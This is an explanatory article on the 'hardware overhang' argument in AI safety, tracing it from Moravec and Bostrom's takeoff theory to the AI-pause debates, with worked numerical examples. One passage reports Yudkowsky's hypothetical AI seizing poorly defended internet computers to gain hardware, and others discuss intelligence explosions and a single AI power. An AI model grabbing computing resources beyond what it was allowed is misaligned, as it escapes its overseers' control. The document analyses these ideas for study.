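# The hardware overhang argument in AI safety, from the classical takeoff theory to the pause debates

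## What "hardware overhang" means

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that developers could turn to AI at short notice, quickly making AI systems much more capable or much more numerous. Some writers call it a "compute overhang." The idea began as a claim about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. If programmers took a long time to find the right software, the world would by then own far more hardware than the software needed. Since 2023 the phrase has appeared mostly in debates over whether companies or governments should pause the training of more capable AI. The worry there is that chips would keep improving during a pause and developers would leap ahead once it ended. The two arguments concern different uses of computing power, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the other.

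### Hardware and software

AI systems improve when developers get more hardware or find better software for the hardware they have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment of the science for policymakers, lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress. For questions about overhang, it is usually enough to distinguish hardware from software, with software covering both algorithms and data.

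Computing work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts. Speed is measured in FLOP per second. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would need about 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months, to do that much work.

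Price-performance is the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys. For AI chips, it has risen by 49% a year since 2023, according to running estimates by the research group Epoch AI (*Trends in AI*, 2026). It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to the newer Blackwell chips. The compute used in frontier training runs (the largest of their time) has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020. Cheaper computing explains only a small part of that growth. Most of it came from higher spending, as training costs rose about 3.5-fold a year.

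Algorithmic progress, the software side, consists of better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho explains how researchers measure it. Suppose a new method needs a quarter of the compute the old one did for the same result. A developer who uses 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method gets a result that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one. Researchers call the larger figure effective compute, which is the physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gain.

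Nobody knows precisely how fast this progress is. Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold. Ho also suspects that much of the gain comes from better data, in which case "algorithmic" is a slightly inaccurate word for it. Still, it seems safe to say that the gain is large. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of training compute as the company's much older GPT-3, but it does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

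Chess offers a cleaner example of better software making up for slower hardware. In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a post on the web forum LessWrong, estimated how small a machine could have done it with later software. The post reports 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8, a strong modern chess program, played slowed-down versions of itself and a series of older programs. The slowed-down versions could search only a limited number of positions per game, and the post matched those limits to the speeds of real machines. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating at about 68 million instructions per second. A desktop PC with a 486 processor from 1994 managed about 70 million, so an ordinary PC from three years before the match was already fast enough to play at his level with later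 software. The games did not run on an actual 486, and the test held memory constant, which may make the old machine look more capable than it was. But the post put the error in its compute estimates at under 50%, which is small compared with a gap of 100 to 1,000 times.

Better software only partly makes up for weaker hardware, though. The modern program's advantage shrank on machines older than the 486, because a very slow computer cannot do much with any program. Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that runs on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach the same level on an old PC. Something similar may hold for language models. Ho cites *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares the transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP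 of training and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Both are tiny amounts of compute by current standards, so applying the trend to today's models requires a long extrapolation. If the trend holds, some of the best software is fully effective only for people who already have a lot of hardware.

### Training a model and running it

AI uses hardware in two different ways, and much of the confusion about overhang comes from mixing them up. In training, a developer feeds a model enormous amounts of data and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The first stage, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the model.

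A trained model is essentially a very large file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, in as many copies as the chips allow. Running a trained model is called inference, and the computing power it takes is called inference compute.

Running one copy of an AI model takes far less hardware than training it. A reader commenting on *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), a blog post from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, guesses that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that the finished model can run on about eight. If those guesses are right, the training chips alone could afterwards have run about 1,250 copies. The commenter adds that the gap widens as models grow. A model three times as large takes about nine times as much compute to train, since developers generally give a larger model more data as well, but only about three times as much to run. Someone replying on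 the AI Impacts blog argues that a single training run can therefore take the world from nobody having some capability to anyone with the weights being able to run a great deal of it, and that the low absolute cost of inference matters more than its ratio to the cost of training.

The number of AI copies the world's hardware could run depends on the model, the year and how much computing each copy has to do. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, which takes more compute per question, so the same chips can answer fewer questions at once. But the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI systems) has been falling roughly five- to tenfold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), because of better chips, better algorithms and economic forces.

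### Takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI at roughly human level, which many writers call artificial general intelligence or AGI, to AI far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one years to decades, but authors draw the lines in different places. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it took months. *AI takeoff*, an entry in LessWrong's reference wiki, counts a takeoff of months as "hard", another word for fast. Some writers also measure takeoff from an earlier point, because they expect AI to speed up its own development well before it reaches human level.

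### The classical sense and the training sense

The older meaning of hardware overhang is about running AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. The hardware may be in use for other work, but its owners could divert it. As soon as one powerful system existed, there would probably be many. In the alternative the page describes, the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so the first powerful AI would cost a great deal to run and would stay rare for a while. Bostrom used the term in the older sense in *Superintelligence* (2014).

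The later meaning is about training. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a short LessWrong post, Zach Stein-Perlman (2023) suggested that if the term was to have one official definition, the best candidate was the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Six months later, in *Cruxes for overhang*, he wrote more broadly that an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, above all by using more training compute. A training overhang can be measured in orders of magnitude. If the largest run so far used 10²⁶ FLOP and a developer could promptly run one of 10²⁸, the overhang is two orders of magnitude.

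There can be a large overhang in the classical sense without any training overhang. Suppose the world has 100,000 AI chips, and a developer uses all of them for a year to train the first human-level system, which needs only ten chips to run one copy. Nobody can quickly train anything larger, because there are no more chips, so there is no training overhang. But as soon as training ends, the same chips can run 10,000 copies, which is a very large overhang in the classical sense.

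Suppose instead that a law limits every training run to 1,000 chips, and that the first human-level system, whenever it comes, needs so much computation for each answer that a single copy uses all 100,000 chips. If the law lapses, developers can go straight to a training run 100 times as large, so there is a training overhang. But there would not be many human-level systems running at once, because the hardware can run only one.

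### One term, many meanings

Stein-Perlman wrote his post because he had recently seen researchers define "hardware overhang" in several different ways, and he linked to five examples. Friends he asked also gave different definitions, most commonly that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. He thought this concept useless. As the discussion under the post explains, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI with arbitrarily good methods, so the definition is meaningless unless one specifies how good the methods are.

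One commenter in that discussion disagreed, and thought it both intelligible and important to ask whether the field is one or a few easy insights away from building AGI with much less compute than the largest training runs so far. The commenter proposed splitting the term in two. A "pre-AGI" overhang exists if researchers could find an algorithm that gets them to AGI before they have scaled training up as far as they can. A "post-AGI" overhang is how much more capable better algorithms could make the first AGI on the same compute. The second idea is close to what others call a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating pace while the hardware stays fixed. Another commenter admitted to using "overhang" for a collection of things, including the chance that a small group far from the frontier makes a breakthrough.

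Published uses support the result of the informal poll, which is thin evidence about a whole field on its own because it covered only an unstated number of friends. *Measuring hardware overhang* applies the term wherever there is enough compute but the algorithms are poor, whether or not anyone could run many copies. The If Anyone Builds It website, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, uses it for a backlog of hardware not yet used for AI, and a few paragraphs later for the chips that are freed when a training run ends. The website accompanies a 2025 book, so the classical sense was still in use well after the pause debates had made the other sense common.

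Stein-Perlman's advice was to define the term at every use or else to avoid it. He recommended the same care with "takeoff speed".

### Two claims

The claim that late software means sudden takeoff uses the classical sense of "hardware overhang." Hardware keeps getting cheaper and more plentiful, whether or not anyone knows how to build human-level AI. When someone finds the software, existing hardware can run very many copies of it, or run it very fast. AI then goes from human level to far beyond it in days or months, instead of the decades it might otherwise have taken.

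The claim that a pause would lead to a sudden jump afterwards uses the training sense of "overhang". A pause is a rule or agreement that stops or caps the training of more capable AI for a time, though proposals differ a good deal in what they would cover. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* illustrates the worry with a worldwide ban on all progress in AI capabilities that lasts five years and then ends completely. Chips keep improving during the ban, so when it ends, developers can immediately train with far more compute than before. Capabilities then grow extremely fast, or even jump, until they are back on their earlier trend. "Catch-up" in these debates means this return towards the level AI would have reached without a pause. It could happen even if the hardware could run only a few copies of the resulting systems.

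## The classical argument, from Moravec to Bostrom

Before "hardware overhang" was a common phrase, several writers used trends in computer hardware to predict when human-level AI would arrive. They estimated how much computing a human brain does, worked out when a computer of that power would be cheap, and expected AI soon afterwards. The classical overhang argument grew out of critics' reply that a powerful computer is no use for AI until somebody knows how to program it.

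### Predicting AI from hardware

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known estimates of the brain's computing power. He started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, around ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec put the brain at 100 million MIPS.

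Moravec used chess as a rough check on his estimate of the brain's computing power. The special-purpose chips in Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. The two figures would be consistent if Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of about a thirtieth, which Moravec thought plausible. The check is weak because nobody had measured that efficiency. Moravec then extended the trend in computer prices and concluded that brain-scale machines would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

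Predicting when hardware will be powerful enough for AI gives a date for AI only if software keeps pace. Moravec thought it did, because he had seen this happen in robotics. A computer of 1 MIPS could track a white line, and one of 100 MIPS could follow a road. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-designed detectors when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and began to learn unusual typefaces from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. But Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed existing computers were already good enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs.

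Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, found versions of the same reasoning in Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. ("Singularity" here means the arrival of AI far beyond human ability.) They reduced it to three steps:

1. Computer hardware keeps improving exponentially, so processing power greater than the human brain's will be inexpensive within several decades.
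2. Once that much processing power is inexpensive, people will probably develop software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within two decades.
3. Therefore there will probably be human-level AI before 2060.

The disputed step is the one from cheap hardware to software, and Vinge himself had doubts about it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected the software to be tricky and to involve many false starts. In that case, he wrote, self-aware machines would come only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. This is most of the overhang argument, but Vinge was writing about when AI would arrive and did not work out how the extra hardware would affect the speed of the transition.

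### Why late software could mean a sudden arrival

Shulman and Sandberg worked out the argument in a talk in Munich in October 2010. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarised the talk the next day. A good part of the talk reviewed the evidence on whether better hardware makes AI better. In many fields the link existed but was weak. Faster computers had helped a lot in chess, text processing and computer vision, but software improvements often produced bigger jumps. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much.

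Sandberg's explanation was that AI depends on rare insights that must come one after another. Researchers must design and run an experiment and see the result before they know what to try next. If so, hiring more of them does not help much. He thought 10,000 people working for one year could probably not beat 1,000 people working for ten. On this view, software progress is slow and may be hard to predict.

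The argument about speed needs a few more premises. They can be set out like this:

1. A human-level AI can do more when it has more hardware, because it can run faster, run in more copies or run as a larger version of itself.
2. The hardware that a given budget buys keeps growing, whether or not anyone has the software.
3. If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as some project can afford to run it, and will use nearly all the hardware the project can get.
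4. If software is what holds AI back, the first human-level AI will appear years after projects could have afforded to run it, and most of their hardware will be spare.
5. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, goes faster if the AI has more hardware at the start.
6. Therefore AI that arrives early will improve gradually at first, at about the pace of hardware, while AI that arrives late can improve very suddenly.

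An optimist about software should then expect AI soon and a fairly gentle transition, while a pessimist should expect AI later and a sharp transition. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth transition, and he worried that a late one would catch most societies unprepared.

"Late" here means late compared with the date when the hardware was good enough, whatever the calendar year. Suppose the brain does a million times more computing than Moravec thought, and human-level AI has to wait for the hardware until 2100. Most people would call that late, but there would be no hardware surplus, and the transition could be smooth. The same is true if hardware stops improving while everyone waits for the software. So a late and smooth transition is hard to defend only for someone who blames the delay on software and expects hardware to keep improving.

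The size of the surplus also depends on which computers AI researchers use. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that the first successful project would run on the largest machine researchers could afford. Moravec expected AI research to wait until brain-scale machines were affordable, because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. But at $1,000 per brain-scale machine, $20 million buys 20,000 of them. Even if AI had arrived exactly on Moravec's schedule, with no software delay, anyone with money to spend could have bought a large surplus of hardware. The economist Robin Hanson raised a closely related question in an exchange of comments on Moravec's paper (Hanson and Moravec 1998). They discussed whether the pace of AI progress depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one available to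 any researcher. If it depends on the typical one, the surplus can be large even when the software is on time.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how big the surplus could get. Suppose that in year 0 a project's budget buys enough computing power to run one human-level AI, but nobody has the software until year 20. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it doubles ten times in that period. The same budget then buys 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much computing power, so the project can run 1,024 copies of the AI as soon as the software works.

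If the software had been ready in year 0, the project would have started with one copy and had two in year 2, four in year 4, and 1,024 only in year 20. The number of copies in year 20 is the same either way, but if the software arrives late, people lose the twenty years they would have had to get used to it.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. If hardware doubles every 18 months, the same delay gives about 10,000 copies, and if it doubles every three years, about 100. At the original rate, a delay of ten years instead of twenty gives only 32 copies.

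The project could also use its surplus to run one copy faster. An AI that runs 1,024 times as fast as a person does a year of thinking in about eight and a half hours, and a forty-year career's worth in about two weeks. Faster processors speed up nearly any program, but if the surplus consists of additional processors, the program runs faster only if it can split its work among them. Some programs can do that much better than others.

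The total amount of thinking is the same in both cases, but the results may be very different. Sandberg expected software to arrive late because he thought research consists of steps that have to follow one another, so extra people add little. If he is right about human researchers, 1,024 artificial ones working at human speed would run into the same problem. One AI running 1,024 times as fast would do better because it would finish each chain of thought sooner, but it would still have to wait for experiments. If a tenth of a research project's time is spent waiting for things that cannot be hurried, even an infinitely fast thinker could finish the project at most ten times as fast.

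The surplus can also be used only once. After the project has filled its machine with 1,024 copies, it can add more only as fast as hardware improves or its budget grows. The jump becomes an intelligence explosion only if the copies then speed up the improvement of AI.

### More hardware for an AI that already exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had connected spare hardware with sudden progress two years before the Munich talk. His essay "Hard Takeoff" (2008) was part of a long debate with Hanson, which the institute later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a fast takeoff was that an AI could rewrite its own methods of thinking. A sudden gain in hardware was one of several other reasons, though he called hardware improvement in some ways the least interesting factor.

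Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and is improving itself very slowly. It calculates that its planned changes will take another fifty years, so it turns to studying the code of operating systems and routers, and takes over all the poorly defended computers on the internet. This gives it many times as much hardware with no change to its software. Yudkowsky added that there may be legal ways to get a lot of computing power quickly, such as renting it.

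How much extra hardware helps depends on the software. Yudkowsky thought that a stupid program would gain little. He pointed out that chess programs that search through possible moves usually need exponentially more computing power to improve steadily, while human players seem to improve steadily with steady study. An AI somewhere in between might get only a tenfold speed-up from 10,000 times as much hardware, but that would still let it make fifty years of planned changes in five.

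Yudkowsky also thought the gain might feed on itself, and he compared the AI to a pile of uranium. In a small pile, most of the neutrons released by splitting atoms escape without splitting another atom. In a larger pile, each neutron behaves the same way but has more uranium to pass through, so it is more likely to split an atom. Above a certain size, the reaction sustains itself and grows. Similarly, each improvement the AI makes to its code now runs on 10,000 times as much hardware, so it helps the AI more in finding the next one.

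The threshold is an average of one further improvement per improvement. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9 more, then 100 improvements lead to 90, then to 81, and the process dies out after about 1,000 in total. If each leads to 1.1, the process keeps growing for as long as that rate holds. A modest gain in hardware could therefore push an AI past the threshold if it was already close. These figures are only illustrative, and Yudkowsky did not estimate how close a real AI would be. He doubted that anyone could calculate the path of a takeoff, and kept to qualitative predictions.

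This route to a surplus requires only that the project have a small share of the world's computers, so it can occur even if the software isn't late. A small group could stumble on a working AI fairly early and still find a thousand times more hardware elsewhere. But a project that had already bought or rented most of the world's suitable computers would have little left to take over.

Yudkowsky described the speed of individual processors as a subtler kind of hardware overhang. Neurons fire perhaps 100 times a second, while processors in 2008 ran at about two billion cycles a second. Anything a brain does in one second must therefore take fewer than 100 sequential steps, with an enormous number of operations running in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel activity only makes up for the slowness of neurons. If so, a well-designed AI on a medium-sized cluster might think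 much faster than a person, even if the cluster did less total computing than a brain. Getting the software right could then bring a sudden jump in the speed of thought.

The ratio between the two speeds is about 20 million, but an AI would not necessarily think 20 million times as fast. A processor does very little in one cycle and might need billions of cycles for a single human thought. The size of the jump would depend on how much of the brain's parallel work a good program could skip, which nobody knew.

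Yudkowsky also described an overhang in experimental data, which people have gathered but do not use efficiently. A better thinker might get new results from old experiments, which would also avoid some of the waiting in the worked example. He gave the idea one sentence and did not say how useful such data might be.

### Copying and "computing overhang"

In an abstract for a book on the singularity, Anna Salamon (2011), then also at the institute, listed four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI, starting with speed and then copying. She wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck. If they were right, there might be enough hardware to run AI at far more than human speed by the time someone had designed it.

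The chapter that followed, Luke Muehlhauser and Salamon's "Intelligence Explosion" (2012), explained why copying matters. Once the first AI exists, copies of it can fill the available hardware without further research, and each copy has everything the original has learned. If one AI gets better at its work, its owners can replace all the others with copies of it, whereas a person who learns something has to teach it to everyone else.

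*Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014), an article in a popular philosophy magazine, called the surplus computing power left when AI software arrives late a "computing overhang". With so much of it available cheaply, AIs could multiply until they outnumbered people, and could run thousands or millions of times as fast as human minds. The article gives this overhang and self-improving AI as two separate reasons for a sudden transition.

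The authors did not say how they arrived at those speeds, or how much hardware it would take to outnumber humanity. In the worked example, a project would need nearly 33 doublings, or about 65 years at two years each, to run 7 billion copies on the budget that once ran one. An AI population larger than the human one is much more plausible if it can use a large share of the world's computers, or if each copy needs far less computing than a brain does.

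### How overhangs make AI easy to improve

Bostrom gave the argument its fullest form in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 4, on how fast a takeoff might be, Bostrom started with an equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort stays constant while recalcitrance falls to a tenth of its earlier level, intelligence grows ten times as fast. Bostrom acknowledged that his equation is only qualitative until someone says how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance. It cannot predict how long a takeoff would take and is mostly useful for sorting the reasons to expect a fast one into two groups.

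Hardware overhang is one reason to expect low recalcitrance. Once a project has human-level software, it can get more intelligence just by running the software on more computers, so the only difficulty is getting them. In the short run, twice the money buys about twice the computers. Bostrom noted that the ease of scaling up depends greatly on how much hardware the project uses at first. A million dollars would increase the hardware of a system that runs on one personal computer by a factor of thousands, but scaling up a system that already fills a supercomputer would cost much more.

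Over a longer period, hardware could get more expensive as owners of AI systems bid against each other for existing computers. Then new factories would add to the supply. Bostrom thought that buying more hardware might easily add several orders of magnitude of computing power, and that purpose-built chips might add one or two more. He said only that there *may* be a surplus when someone creates human-level software.

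Brain emulation, which means copying a particular brain into a computer in enough detail for the copy to work, can also produce an overhang. It requires fast computers, brain scanners, and software that turns the scans into a working model. If scanning is the last of these to succeed, hardware may already have been plentiful for years. Bostrom added that developers might then have put little effort into efficiency, so the first working emulation could be easy to make more efficient right away. Sandberg nevertheless saw emulation as a possible way to avoid a late and sudden arrival, if it came early enough to be limited by hardware.

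Bostrom's "content overhang" is a surplus of things to read. An AI might understand text as well as a ten-year-old but read at the speed of a computer. It would think faster than an adult and remember more, but know much less, so overall it might be about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it could read and master everything in the Library of Congress, and would then know more than anyone alive without any improvement to its algorithms. This depends on the AI reaching human level before it has read the library. If it needed to read most of that text to understand anything at all, the surplus would be gone by the time it reached human level.

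Bostrom also mentioned an "algorithm overhang", a stock of improvements that people have designed but not yet used in the system. He thought it was possible but perhaps less likely than a surplus of content.

The equation's other term, optimization power, can make a takeoff fast even when recalcitrance is not low. Bostrom expected effort to increase after a project reached human level, because success would attract money and researchers. Later the AI might do most of the work of improving itself, a point he called the crossover. From then on, each gain in ability would increase the effort going into the next one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky had made this feedback the central problem, asking how much an AI improves when it puts its extra thinking into giving itself faster computers or better algorithms.

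In Bostrom's account, spare hardware therefore speeds up improvement in two ways. It makes the system easier to improve, and it runs extra copies that can work on improving it. Suppose that a team of 100 people is working on the AI in the earlier example when its 1,024 copies join them, each as good as one researcher. Optimization power rises from 100 to 1,124, or about elevenfold. If recalcitrance stays the same, the rate of improvement rises by the same factor. But this calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, which Sandberg denied when he explained why the software would be late. Anyone who predicts both a long software delay and a research boom from extra copies has to explain why the copies would succeed where extra people had not. The best answer is probably that the copies could run very fast.

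### How much software had mattered

*Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report to the US president by his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), gave a striking example of progress in software from the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of about 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

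Nobody waited 82 years, of course, so the figure must come from a calculation. Slides by the optimization expert Robert Bixby seem to show where it came from. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, describes what looks like the same problem, with 401,640 constraints and about 1.6 million variables. He ran old and new versions of a commercial program called CPLEX on a single computer:

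| Version of CPLEX | Time to solve the problem | Speed-up from software alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 1997 | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 2003 | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

If a 1988 computer was 1,000 times slower, the oldest version would have needed 29,800 days on it, or 82 years. So the software factor comes from a test on one machine, and the hardware factor is a round number for how much faster processors had become.

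The test shows that software can improve far more than hardware over the same period, at least for some problems. This supports the overhang argument in two ways. It makes it more believable that missing software, rather than slow computers, was holding AI back. It also suggests that the first working AI programs might be very inefficient, so later versions could run much more efficiently on the same machines.

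It is only one problem, however, and it has an exactly defined correct answer. PCAST presented it as an example from numerical computing, where progress is easy to measure, not as an average for all software. Bixby's figures are also very large for a related and usually harder class of problems, in which some quantities must be whole numbers. He estimated that a 2015 program on a 1991 computer would beat a 1991 program on a 2015 computer by a factor of about 400.

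Those harder problems also provide a real case of something like Bostrom's algorithm overhang. According to Bixby, mathematicians had published useful techniques since the 1950s, but commercial programs used an older approach until 1998. Then a new generation of programs incorporated many of the published techniques at once, and performance jumped. Bixby described this as mining a "theoretical backlog".

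### Late and all at once

The conclusion that takeoff will be sudden depends mainly on the premise that the decisive software arrives late and all at once. The other premises are easier to accept, since hardware had been getting cheaper for decades and anyone can copy a program. But if the software comes in many small steps, a long delay need not leave any surplus hardware when the first human-level AI appears.

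A change to the worked example shows this. Hardware still doubles every two years, and the project has the same software in year 20 as before, but researchers now develop it gradually. In year 0, running one human-level AI with the best available methods would take 1,024 times as much hardware as the project has. Better methods halve that requirement every two years, so the ratio of required to available hardware falls by a factor of four every two years. It reaches one in year 10, when the first copy runs and takes up the whole machine.

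| Year | Copies if the software is ready at the start | Copies if it improves gradually | Copies if it comes all at once in year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 128 | 16 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

With gradual progress, the number of copies quadruples every two years, which is fast, but a thousand copies don't appear all at once. There is no overhang in year 10, even though the hardware in year 0 was already good enough to run the final version of the software.

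The classical authors gave some reasons to think the last step might be a big one. Bostrom wrote that if one missing insight delays human-level AI for a long time, AI might jump from below human level to far above it once programmers find that insight. He also described an AI with two parts, one relying on special tricks and the other on general reasoning. As long as the tricks give better answers, improvements in general reasoning don't change what the system can do. Once general reasoning overtakes the tricks, the system suddenly starts to improve.

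Bostrom also quoted Yudkowsky's argument that people may not notice AI progress until very late. People see an enormous gap between a fool and Einstein, and anything less intelligent than the fool just looks stupid to them. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, however, the fool and Einstein are close together, so an AI moving steadily along that scale would seem to go from useless to brilliant in a very short time. That apparent jump would come mostly from how people perceive the progress, whereas the hardware surplus in the worked example requires an actual jump in what the software can do.

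In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky looked for evidence of such jumps in evolution. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, yet only humans build rockets, so a few final changes to a brain may make a great difference. He considered this only weakly suggestive, because the two lines separated long enough ago for many changes to add up, and because programmers do not work the way evolution does.

The software record that people cited at the time shows both patterns. Performance on the whole-number problems jumped in 1998, when programmers adopted techniques that had been available for decades. The time needed to solve the planning problem fell 480-fold by 1997 and about another 90-fold by 2003. Bixby's slides credit the record time to the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig had invented in 1947 and which had since undergone years of work. This record doesn't settle how human-level AI would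 arrive, because a planning program is useful at every stage of its improvement, while Bostrom was imagining software that might be of little use until the last piece was in place. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on his book, commented in *Superintelligence 6* (2014) that a single late insight of this kind is conceivable but seems rare in large projects, and that nothing about intelligence makes it especially likely in AI.

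## The first policy advice and the first objections, 2010 to 2019

According to the classical argument, a sudden takeoff would result from hardware accumulating before the software is ready. If that is right, slowing hardware progress or developing the software sooner would make takeoff gentler. Sandberg considered both options in 2010. By 2014, readers of Bostrom's book were objecting that developers would use up any spare hardware well before AI reached human level, and this was still being debated in 2019.

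### Slower chips or earlier software

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg gave reasons besides the surprise to worry about a late and sudden takeoff. There would be little time to make the AI docile. Whoever came first would also have a strong advantage, which would give every project a reason to cut corners on safety.

Sandberg thought that if AI seemed to make little progress apart from an occasional significant advance, people might conclude that software was the main limit. They could then prepare for a breakthrough that would arrive when there was already a large surplus of hardware. His suggestions included teaching researchers to recognise the risk, creating incentives against arms races, and perhaps deliberately slowing Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. He did not expect much of this to happen. Most groups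 would not see the breakthrough coming, so they would have little reason to maintain expensive protections, and he doubted that anyone would want slower chips.

The alternative was to develop AI sooner, while hardware was still scarce. Researchers could try to remove the software limits immediately, but Sandberg presumed this was very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. He was more hopeful about brain emulation, which people could speed up immediately by working on scanning technology and the related neuroscience. But if neuroscience proved to be the bottleneck, emulation would also arrive late, when there was already a large hardware surplus.

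The worked example, in which the project starts with 1,024 copies in year 20, shows how the two policies differ. If governments lengthen hardware's doubling time from two years to four, the project starts with 32 copies. It also starts with 32 if researchers find the software in year 10 instead. The surplus is the same, but people have twenty years to prepare under the first policy, compared with ten under the second. Slower hardware progress also means that the number of copies later doubles every four years instead of every two.

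The later case against a pause builds on the advice to hurry the software. If the danger comes from hardware accumulating while AI lags behind, a rule that holds AI back while chip makers carry on could increase that danger. Sandberg did not discuss such a rule, and slowing hardware progress would also shrink the overhang. His advice to hurry was also meant for people who think a late, sharp takeoff is likely. Someone who expects software to keep up with hardware would not expect an overhang, and so would not have this reason to rush.

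### Bostrom on faster hardware

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad for the world. *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a post from Katja Grace's reading group, summarises his reasons. One is that better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner. Bostrom thought the risk to the world of staying as it is was fairly low compared with the risk of the transition to AI, so he saw little harm in waiting.

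With more hardware, developers also need less understanding to build AI. They can rely on brute force, for instance by having computers search enormous numbers of designs, and may end up with a system that works without anyone knowing why.

Bostrom's other reasons concern the overhang. With more spare hardware, the intelligence explosion goes faster and people have less opportunity to respond during it. It is also harder to limit how much hardware the AI can access. Plentiful hardware also gives small projects a better chance against large ones, which Bostrom considered a disadvantage because he expected small projects to care less about safety.

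Bostrom saw one advantage in a faster explosion. It makes a "singleton" more likely, his term for a single power that makes the most important decisions for the whole world. A slower takeoff gives rivals time to catch up, and he thought a world of several competing AI powers would probably be worse. But the benefit depends on who becomes the singleton. If cheap hardware helps small, careless projects and a fast takeoff gives control to whichever project is first, the singleton could come from one of those careless projects.

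This verdict rests on what Bostrom called the impersonal perspective, which gives weight to people who do not exist yet. He thought speed looks better for people alive now, because most of them will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. According to the reading-group post, even someone who cares only about the living should become cautious again once they have a modest chance of a much longer life, since they would then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

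The post also reports objections from Kenzi Amodei, who doubted that waiting is so safe. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation. At least one step on the way from a lifeless star to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must therefore be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something tends to stop civilisations at about this stage. It probably isn't runaway AI, because an AI that colonised space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced. So other dangers may be greater than Bostrom assumed, and waiting may be riskier. One commenter replied that an AI could destroy its makers and then stay at home, in which case the absence of visible civilisations is little evidence about the danger from AI.

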